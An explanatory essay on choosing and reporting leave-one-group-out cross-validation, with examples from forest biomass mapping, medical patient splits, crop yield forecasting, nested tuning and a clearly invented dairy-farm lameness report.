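Leave-one-group-out validation is the wrong test when the data a model will predict is more or less similar to its training data than a held-out group is. It is too harsh when the model will predict for a farm that has supplied data for years. It can be too lenient when the model will predict next year's harvest, because it lets the model train on years after the test year. Ecologists and medical researchers have argued about this at length, largely because they expect different things to be new when a model is in use.

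### A forest map that failed away from its data

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) studied maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare. They took measurements of 11.8 million trees from inventories of central African logging concessions and averaged them over 1 km squares, keeping 28,225 squares after filtering. They used a random forest to predict the biomass of each square from satellite images, climate, terrain and soil.

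With ten random folds, R² was 0.53 and the RMSE was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. But squares up to about 120 km apart tend to have similar biomass, and most test squares had training squares close by. The researchers therefore grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the RMSE rose to 77.5, only about 5% below the 82 obtained by always predicting the training average. (R² here is the squared correlation between predictions and measurements, which ignores constant bias.)

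They also tested the model on single squares after removing all training squares within a given radius. R² averaged 0.50 with no exclusion radius, about 0.15 at 50 km and roughly zero beyond 100 km. A random forest trained only on each square's coordinates did about as well at every distance. The satellite and environmental inputs could locate a square to within about 25 km, so the original model had probably used them as a substitute for coordinates.

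Removing training squares near a test square can also remove the only training data with similar conditions. To limit this, Ploton and colleagues discarded test squares whose inputs fell outside the range of the remaining training data. A test square within that range can still lack similar training squares.

### The argument from sampling

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They define a map's accuracy as an average over all N of its cells:

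RMSE = √(sum of squared errors over all N cells / N).

To estimate the mean squared error of a whole biomass map, one can draw cells at random, measure the biomass there and average the squared errors. Every cell has the same chance of selection, so the estimate is unbiased. The test cells don't have to be far from training cells. If most of the map is close to training cells, most of the test cells should be too.

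Suppose a map has 100 cells. The squared error is 1 in each of the 80 cells near training data and 4 in each of the other 20, so the mean squared error is 1.6. Testing on a random sample of the map's cells gives 1.6 on average. A test that always keeps training data far away gives about 4. If all the training cells are among those 80, random folds give about 1, because every test cell then has close neighbours in the training data.

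To test the validation methods, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth. The map covered 928 by 1,642 km and had about 1.5 million cells. They drew 500 training cells, fitted a random forest with 28 inputs, and compared its true RMSE over the whole map with each method's estimate. They did this 500 times for each of three layouts of training cells: a regular grid, a random scatter and clusters.

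Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates for the grid and the random scatter but were too optimistic for the clusters. Holding out spatial clusters was too pessimistic in all three layouts. Removing all training cells within 350 km of the test cell was even worse. A separate random sample of 500 test cells gave unbiased estimates that varied little. Wadoux and colleagues show the sizes of the errors in a chart but do not state them in the text.

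The size of the area helps explain the pessimism. With 500 training cells scattered at random, a cell on the map is on average about 28 km from the nearest training cell. In the strictest test, the model had to predict from at least 350 km away. For a cell in the middle of the map, this removed about a quarter of the training data.

This doesn't make the R² of 0.53 in Africa trustworthy. The African inventories form dense clusters with large gaps between them, and random folds were too optimistic for clustered samples in the Amazon. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues, members of the same group, tested the African layout in a 2022 follow-up, *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*. They mapped biomass and soil carbon in western Europe from 5,000 training points, and one of their five layouts copied the arrangement of the African squares. For that layout,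 random folds were strongly optimistic and holding out spatial blocks came closest to the true accuracy. For evenly or randomly spread points, random folds were within 10% of the truth in nearly all samples, while spatial blocks overstated the error every time.

The African map's R² is therefore about 0.5 in places close to measured forest and near zero in places more than 100 km away. Its overall accuracy depends on how much of the map lies at each distance.

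### Matching the folds to the map

In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) propose that the test should be as difficult as the predictions the map requires. One way to achieve this is to choose folds in which the test points are about as far from the training data as the cells of the map are. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, in *kNNDM CV*, describe a method for this called k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching:

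1. For each location on the map, find the distance to the nearest training point.
2. Check whether the training points are clustered relative to the map. If they are not, use random folds.
3. If they are, form many candidate sets of folds, from a few large clusters of points to many small ones.
4. For each candidate, find the distance from every training point to the nearest training point in another fold.
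5. Choose the candidate whose distances best match those from step 1.

The measure of mismatch is

W = ∫ |F(r) − M(r)| dr,

where F(r) is the share of distances between folds that are at most r, and M(r) is the same share for the map. With equally many distances in both sets, W is the average difference after sorting each set. Suppose three map locations are 10, 20 and 60 km from the nearest training point. If random folds give distances of 5, 10 and 15 km, W is (5 + 10 + 45)/3 = 20 km. If larger clusters give 10, 25 and 55 km, W is (0 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 3 km, so the method prefers the larger clusters.

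In simulations with 100 training points on the Iberian Peninsula, matched folds gave reasonably reliable error estimates for all five layouts. Random folds failed when the points were clustered, and spatial folds usually overstated the error.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer also reran the Amazon experiment with additional layouts. Matched folds gave reliable estimates except when all the training points lay outside the region to be mapped. In that case, both matched and spatial folds gave overly optimistic estimates, because the new region had conditions that the training data lacked. The researchers recommend limiting both the map and its accuracy figure to places whose inputs differ from the training data no more than the inputs tested in cross-validation did.

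Another approach is to keep random folds but give more weight to errors from sparsely sampled areas, as de Bruin and colleagues did. In the map of 100 cells, suppose the poorly covered part makes up 20% of the map but contains only 5% of the test points. The unweighted mean squared error is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15. Weighting the two parts by their share of the map gives 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.6, the correct value. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, also base the weights on environmental conditions and distance from the training data. Weighting cannot help where there are no test points. In western Europe, weighting worked well for moderate clustering but left substantial bias when clustering was strong.

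### New patients or known ones?

Medical researchers disagree about whether to hold out whole patients or split their records at random. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and 28 (45%) had split the records at random. Among the random-split papers from which they could extract an error figure, the median error was 5.6%, compared with 13.0% in the papers that held out whole people. The two sets of papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

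In the exchange published by Little and colleagues, Max Little objects to holding out people mainly on statistical grounds. Suppose each row comes independently from one of a fixed set of people, each with their own typical values. A random split then gives the training and test rows the same distribution, so it correctly estimates the error on the next row. Holding out a person makes the two distributions differ. In the voice recordings Little examined, the average correlation between successive measurements from the same person was only 0.06. He concluded that the dependence between rows that is supposed to justify holding out people was effectively absent.

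The right test depends on whether the next row of data will come from a person already in the dataset. In Little's model it does, but Saeb and colleagues want to diagnose new people. In their walking-speed example, the perfect random-split score is correct for another measurement of the same four people, but not for anyone new. Little's calculation is right for the case he models, but a doctor rarely needs a model to diagnose patients whose diagnosis is already in the training data. The low correlation between successive measurements doesn't settle which test to use, because it doesn't show whether a new patient will resemble the old ones.

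Gaël Varoquaux, the third contributor to the exchange, argues that the model's intended use should determine how the data are split. If the model is for new patients, all of a patient's rows belong on the same side of the split. If it will follow known patients over time, their earlier rows belong in the training data and their later rows in the test data. Saeb and colleagues point out that a random split is wrong even for this second use, because it lets the model train on a patient's later rows and be tested on earlier ones.

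### When the test year lies between training years

Leave-one-year-out validation has the same problem when the model is meant to forecast. In the test, the model only has to fill a gap between known years, but a forecaster has no later years to learn from.

Suppose a region's yield has no trend but changes each year by an independent random amount with variance s². The best estimate of a missing year's yield is the average of the yields in the years before and after it. The error is half the difference between two yearly changes, so its variance is (s² + s²)/4 = s²/2. The best forecast of the next year's yield is the current year's yield, and its error has variance s². Leave-one-year-out validation therefore understates the forecaster's mean squared error by half and the RMSE by 29%.

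A steady trend makes the problem worse for decision trees, which predict averages of training outcomes and so cannot predict a yield above the highest in their training data. In the Punjab study by Asif and colleagues, the random forest with the year as an input lost its advantage over the straight trend line in forward chaining. Its RMSE rose from 0.14 to 0.33 tons per hectare, while the line's rose only from 0.24 to 0.32. Forward chaining also used fewer training years and tested only the later years, which may be why the line's error rose too.

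Inputs from earlier years can also cause leakage. Fofanah avoided random splits of the Sierra Leone data because such inputs let information pass between held-out years and neighbouring training years. Leave-one-year-out validation doesn't prevent this leakage. If 2000 is held out and the previous year's yield is an input, the 2000 yield is the outcome to be predicted but also an input in the training row for 2001.

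Forward chaining is the better test when the model will forecast and yields have a trend or carry over from year to year. *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (2026) uses it for the last five years of each dataset, retraining the models every year as a forecasting service would. *A Bayesian Ensemble Projection of Climate Change and Technological Impacts* (2025) uses a version that scores a model by the probability it gave to the yield that followed.

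However, forward chaining leaves fewer years for testing. With ten years of data and at least five needed for training, only five remain for testing, and the first model is trained on only half the data. *Yield forecasting with machine learning and small data* (2021) instead evaluates forecasts by nested leave-one-year-out validation, which tests on every year. This is reasonable if the years are exchangeable, for example because yields depend on the weather and have no trend. Leave-one-year-out validation is also the right test for a model that fills gaps in historical records. A study of US maize, *An empirical, Bayesian approach to modelling the impact of weather* (2020), runs both tests and calls forward chaining the stricter one.

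### Three uses for one yield model

These cases support Hornung and colleagues' general rule that the split should imitate what will be new when the model is in use. To see how much this matters, suppose each farm's yield in a given year is the sum of a common mean, a farm effect with variance 4, a year effect with variance 1 and noise with variance 1. The year effects are independent, and there are enough farms and years to estimate every known effect precisely. The model's only inputs are the farm and the year.

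| Use | Unknown when predicting | Expected squared error | Matching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known farm, next year | Year effect, noise | 2 | Hold out years |
| New farm, this year | Farm effect, noise | 5 | Hold out farms |
| New farm, next year | Farm effect, year effect, noise | 6 | Hold out both |

A random split gives an error of 1, which is too low for all three uses. Leave-one-farm-out validation gives 5, which is correct for a new farm this year but 2.5 times the error on a known farm next year. Leave-one-year-out validation gives 2, which is correct for a known farm next year but a third of the error on a new farm next year. If yields had a trend, testing for either next-year use would also require training only on earlier years.

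The second use is rarer than it looks, because the model can estimate this year's effect only if other farms have already reported their outcomes. No farm has yield to report before the harvest, so a yield prediction made then for a new farm this year is an example of the third use. The second use is realistic for lameness, which vets can record all year round.

Testing the third use takes more data. To test farm A in 2024, the researcher trains only on other farms and only on years before 2024. With ten farms, eight years of data ending in 2024 and one row per farm and year, this leaves 63 of the 80 rows for training. The researcher discards the 16 other rows that share the test row's farm or year.

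Without other inputs, wheat yields in Punjab are much harder to predict for a new district than for a new season in a known district. Predicting each known district's average yield had an RMSE of 0.26 tons per hectare on held-out seasons. For a new district, a model could only predict the overall average, and its RMSE would be close to the standard deviation of all the yields, which is about 0.6 based on the published scores.

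You can't tell from the rule which differences matter most. In *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025) predicted where a species of gentian grows in Norway and Sweden. They compared cross-validation scores on data from 2003 to 2018 with performance on data from 1994 to 2002. Holding out large blocks of land or clusters of places with similar environments worked best, but even those scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 with performance in the earlier period. According to the rule, holding out both places and periods should have done better, but holding out periods as well brought only modest benefits, perhaps because conditions changed only moderately over time.

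### Where the sides still disagree

The mapmakers agree that a random sample of the mapped area is the best test, and that cross-validation cannot show how accurate predictions are in regions unlike the training data. They disagree about whether one can validate a model separately from its map. Ploton and colleagues asked whether satellite and environmental data predict biomass at all, which matters if someone applies the model to another region or a later date. Wadoux and colleagues object that nobody has defined what validating a mapping model means, and that Ploton's African study measured map accuracy anyway. The comparison with a model that used only the coordinates seems to answer Ploton's question more directly than either kind of cross-validation.

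When there is no random sample, De Bruin and colleagues recommend weighted errors for moderately clustered data, while Linnenbrink and colleagues accept both weighting and matched folds. The evidence for both methods comes largely from simulations that treat an existing map or an artificial surface as the truth.

In medicine, Little accepts that models can recognise patients but opposes a general requirement to hold them out. If healthy people and patients differ in age, as in the sleep-disorder data, holding out patients does not help, and readers may trust the result because the researchers followed the prescribed method. Little would test with both random splits and held-out patients, treat an unexpected gap between the results as a sign of a confounder (a factor such as age that is linked to both the inputs and the diagnosis), and fix the confounding. Saeb and colleagues agree that holding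 out patients can still be too lenient, especially if developers adjust a model after seeing its test results, but they urge anyone building a diagnostic model to avoid random splits.

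## How should a leave-one-group-out test be set up and reported?

The researcher should hold out whatever will be new when the model is used, such as years, sites or farms, and exclude it from data preparation and tuning as well as training. The report should give each group's score and compare it with that of a simple baseline. These decisions are best made in this order, because careful tuning cannot fix a test that holds out the wrong rows.

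### Choose the group and merge related ones

Rows often belong to groups at several levels. Baygin and colleagues recommend writing out the hierarchy, for example hospital, patient, eye and image, and choosing the level that will be new in use. All the data from one group at that level then stays on the same side of the split. If the model is for new patients, both eyes of a patient stay together. If doctors will use the model on a patient's second eye after examining the first, splitting by eye is correct.

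Groups with different labels may still share an origin. Two farms may have the same owner and hoof trimmer, and two datasets may contain the same texts. Such groups aren't fully independent tests, so it makes sense to merge them, even though this leaves fewer groups and a wider margin of error. Shulman merged the two files from each drone flight, and Fomin merged two nearly identical sets of prompts. Researchers can look for shared origins by searching for near-copies across groups and by asking who collected the data and with what equipment.

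*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) shows how much the choice of group can matter. Johnson and Abshire built AI agents that operate X-ray microscopes. A language model receives a task, such as centring a sample, and calls software tools that move the instrument. The configurations differed in the language model, the number of cooperating agents and the reference texts the agents could look up, among other things. Using 1,949 runs, which covered 105 configurations and 53 tasks, they trained models to predict whether a run would pass, to see if past results could identify good configurations. The table gives the AUC of these predictions.

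| Held out | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole configurations | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Whole tasks | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The random forest predicts fairly well how a new configuration will do on familiar tasks, but its performance on new tasks is close to chance. Its most important input was task identity. Many simple tasks passed under almost every configuration and several long ones nearly always failed, so the forest could score well by learning which tasks are hard. A fair baseline for the 0.78 score would be each task's pass rate in the training runs.

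The score on new tasks is also hard to interpret. When Johnson and Abshire held out tasks, they removed task identity from the inputs, so the models had no information about how hard a new task was. A pooled AUC compares passed and failed runs from different tasks, and task difficulty often determines which runs pass. A model could therefore rank configurations well within each task and still have a pooled AUC not far above 0.5. Leaving out the tasks that almost every configuration passed made little difference, but the very hard tasks remained. Calculating the AUC within each held-out task would show more directly whether the models can help choose a configuration.

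### Prepare the data within the training groups

Like rescaling, filling in missing values and selecting inputs must use only the training groups in each round.

Selecting inputs is especially risky because it usually relies on the outcomes. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with 60 cases whose labels are random, so no model can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new cases. Selecting inputs on all 60 cases before cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while selecting them again within each training set gives 51.7%. Among many random inputs, a few will happen to correlate with the labels across all 60 cases, including those later used for testing. Holding out whole groups does not prevent this if the researcher has already selected the inputs using data from all groups.

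Using the held-out group's inputs can be legitimate if the same information will be available when the model is used. For example, a researcher may rescale a held-out farm's readings by that farm's own average if every new farm will supply a batch of readings before it needs its first prediction.

Software can catch some mistakes. In *EMFE* (2026), a study of models that recognise malaria in images of blood cells, the program compares the patient labels of the training and test data before every fit and stops if any patient is in both. This check takes almost no effort, but it won't detect a patient registered under two labels or inputs rescaled before the split.

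### Choose settings by nested validation

Most learning methods have settings, such as the number of inputs or the depth of a decision tree. Running leave-one-group-out validation once for each setting and reporting the best score tends to overstate accuracy, because the best score is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each measured score has an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the 20 scores will average about 87.5%. Real scores share the same test groups, so their errors are correlated and the overstatement is usually smaller. It is larger with fewer groups, because each score is noisier.

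Nested validation avoids this by choosing the settings on different groups from the one used for the final score. Dinh and Aires (2022) describe a version for short yield records in *Nested leave-two-out cross-validation for the optimal crop yield model selection*. Suppose a researcher has ten years of data, 2011 to 2020, and wants to predict yield from three of 12 monthly weather variables. There are 220 ways to choose the three variables, and each is a candidate model.

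1. Set aside 2011 as the test year.
2. Set aside 2012 as the validation year, fit all 220 candidates to the remaining eight years, and record their errors on 2012.
3. Repeat step 2 with each year from 2013 to 2020 as the validation year, and choose the candidate with the lowest average validation error.
4. Only now calculate the chosen candidate's error on 2011. Dinh and Aires average over its nine fitted versions. A common alternative is to refit it to all nine years first.
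5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with every other year as the test year, and average the ten test errors.

With n years, there are n × (n − 1) ways to choose a test year and a validation year, or 90 for ten years. Each candidate needs only 45 fits, because a model trained without 2011 and 2012 is the same whichever of them is the test year. For 220 candidates, that makes 9,900 fits, compared with 2,200 for ordinary leave-one-year-out validation.

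The chosen variables may differ from one test year to the next. The final score therefore measures the whole procedure, including variable selection, rather than one set of variables. To build the model for use, the researcher applies the same selection procedure to all ten years, then fits a model with the selected variables to those years.

When there are many groups, the inner round can hold out several at a time to save computation, as in *Machine learning models for Si nanoparticle growth in nonthermal plasma* (2025). *EMFE* uses 20 outer folds and three inner folds, and keeps all of a patient's images in the same fold in both rounds.

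Dinh and Aires tested their nested method on 19 years of coffee yields from a district in Vietnam. With ordinary leave-one-year-out validation, the error kept falling as they allowed more weather variables, up to the maximum of six. With the nested method, the error on the test years was lowest with three variables and then rose. For maize in France, three-variable models chosen with ordinary validation had errors of 10% to 18% of normal yield in many regions, while those chosen with the nested method often had errors below 10%.

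These gains may be somewhat overstated. Dinh and Aires used the errors on the test years to decide how many variables the model could use and how many candidates to choose them from. For French maize, they settled on three variables from a list of only three, which left nothing to choose in the inner round. They had made the important decisions in the outer round, where such decisions bias the score in the same way as before. A stricter test would also choose the number of variables and the length of the list in the inner round.

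### Random or grouped folds for tuning?

The inner folds can be random or grouped. Either way, the outer score is a fair test of the resulting procedure, because the test group isn't used to choose the settings or inputs. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) points out that the type of inner fold affects the quality of the final model only if it changes which settings or inputs are selected.

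In principle, grouped folds should be better for tuning, because random folds favour settings that help a model memorise its training groups, but the evidence is mixed. Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, trained random forests to predict maize yields from a global crop simulation. They held out the last six years and two regions, and used different kinds of folds on the remaining data to choose settings and inputs. On the held-out years and regions, the median R² was 0.37 after tuning with random folds and 0.42 after tuning with blocks of years or clusters of similar climate. Tuning with geographical clusters gave worse results than tuning with random folds.

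An untuned forest with all 37 inputs had an R² of 0.40 on the same test. Tuning with random folds gave a slightly worse model than no tuning, and the best kind of grouped tuning raised R² by only 0.02. This is probably partly because the tuned forests could use at most 20 inputs. The type of fold mattered far more for estimating performance than for tuning, since the untuned forest's R² was 0.82 when estimated with random folds.

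Other evidence comes from image and sound recognition, where the groups include hospitals, camera locations and drawing styles. The table shows average accuracy (%) on new groups for different ways of choosing settings. In the last column, the settings were chosen using data from the test group itself, which is impossible in practice but shows roughly how much accuracy could improve with better tuning.

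| Study | Random validation | Leave-one-group-out | Clusters | Chosen on the test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, seven datasets | 67.0 | 63.8 | – | 68.9 |
| The same without Colored MNIST | 69.5 | 68.7 | – | 70.7 |
| Napoli and White, six datasets | 74.7 | 75.6 | 77.0 to 77.7 | 80.1 |

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) found that random validation led to better settings than leave-one-group-out validation. The first two rows are for ordinary training, without special methods for new groups. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial set of coloured digits in which the relation between image and label changes from group to group. Without Colored MNIST, the gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

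Napoli and White (2024), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, make the validation data as different as possible from the training data. A neural network first converts each row into a list of numbers. An algorithm then divides the rows into two clusters that have the same mix of classes but whose averages are as far apart as possible. One cluster is used for training and the other for validation. The method doesn't need group labels, so it can also split the data by differences that nobody recorded, such as the weather in wildlife photographs.

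Clustering closed about half of the gap between random validation and choosing on the test group, and leave-one-group-out validation closed 28%, but the difference between the two was within the margin of error. Napoli and White deliberately chose combinations of datasets and training methods where better tuning had room to help, so typical gains are probably smaller.

Napoli and White point out that leave-one-group-out tuning leaves the model one fewer group to learn from. When they chose settings for both kinds of model on the test group, models trained without the validation group scored 76.9%, against 80.1% for models trained on a random part of all groups. Refitting the model to all training groups after tuning should avoid most of this loss. They suggest that the loss may explain the 2020 result, but the models in that study had already been refitted to all training groups. A more likely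 explanation is that the best settings for a model trained on two groups are not always the best for one trained on three.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, also mentioned this possibility and ran a stricter comparison. Zaveri used two image datasets to develop a rule for choosing among 64 settings. The rule shortlists the 16 settings that score best in random validation, then picks the one with the highest average leave-one-group-out score minus the standard deviation between groups. Subtracting the standard deviation favours settings that work consistently. Zaveri then tested the rule, unchanged, on 14 groups from two other datasets, one of wild animals at different camera locations and one of the back seats of different car models.

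The rule improved accuracy by an average of 0.1 points over random validation alone (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0). It did better on five groups and worse on nine, with differences ranging from −4.3 to +2.7 points. In all 14 cases, the setting it chose had scored better on the rule's own criterion than the setting selected by random validation. A better score on the known groups therefore poorly predicted which of two good settings would do better on a new group.

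This suggests that grouped tuning is unlikely to help much, although it is a sensible default when there are enough groups and enough computing time. Grouping matters more in the outer test. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) cites a similar finding for maps, where tuning was less sensitive to spatial structure but the performance estimate still required spatial folds.

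### What to report

Medical researchers have a reporting checklist for prediction models based on data from several hospitals, studies or other clusters (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*). Patients, outcomes and the effects of the inputs can all differ between clusters.

Readers need each group's score because an average may describe no group well. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, a model classifies short EEG segments from 30 people. Its accuracy is 97% under a random split and averages 71% on new people, with individual scores ranging from 50% to 95%. Baygin and colleagues also advise against averaging results for new patients with results for new hospitals, because the two measure different things.

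Suppose the lameness researcher has recruited eight farms and has run the test as described above. The baseline calls every cow sound. With invented results, the main table could look like this:

| Held-out farm | Cows | Lame | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 16 | 72 | 90% | 80% |
| B | 60 | 15 | 51 | 85% | 75% |
| C | 50 | 10 | 44 | 88% | 80% |
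| D | 50 | 20 | 31 | 62% | 60% |
| E | 50 | 10 | 43 | 86% | 80% |
| F | 40 | 12 | 34 | 85% | 70% |
| G | 40 | 8 | 36 | 90% | 80% |
| H | 30 | 9 | 24 | 80% | 70% |

A short text could accompany it:

> The test estimates accuracy on a new dairy farm similar to the eight in the study, which all volunteered and lie in one region. Two neighbouring barns with the same owner count as one farm (A). In each round, rescaling, input selection and tuning used only data from the seven training farms. Average accuracy over the held-out farms was 83% (95% interval 77% to 88%, from resampling farms). The baseline averaged 74%, so the model gained 9 points (6 to 11). The worst result was 62% on farm D, where the model barely beat the baseline. Pooled accuracy over all 400 cows was 84%, compared with 92% under a random split.

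To calculate the interval, the researcher draws eight farms at random from the eight in the table, putting each one back after it is drawn, so a farm can appear more than once or not at all. The researcher averages the eight scores, repeats the draw and the averaging thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

With so few farms, even this interval is probably too narrow. A standard calculation from the eight scores, which allows for the small number of farms, gives 76% to 91%. Neither method fully accounts for the overlap in training data between rounds.

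The interval for the gain over the baseline is narrower because the model and the baseline are tested on the same farms, and farm D is difficult for both. A farmer deciding whether to buy the system needs more than accuracy, so the full report should also give, for each farm, the share of lame cows detected and the number of false alarms, at a threshold chosen without using that farm's outcomes.
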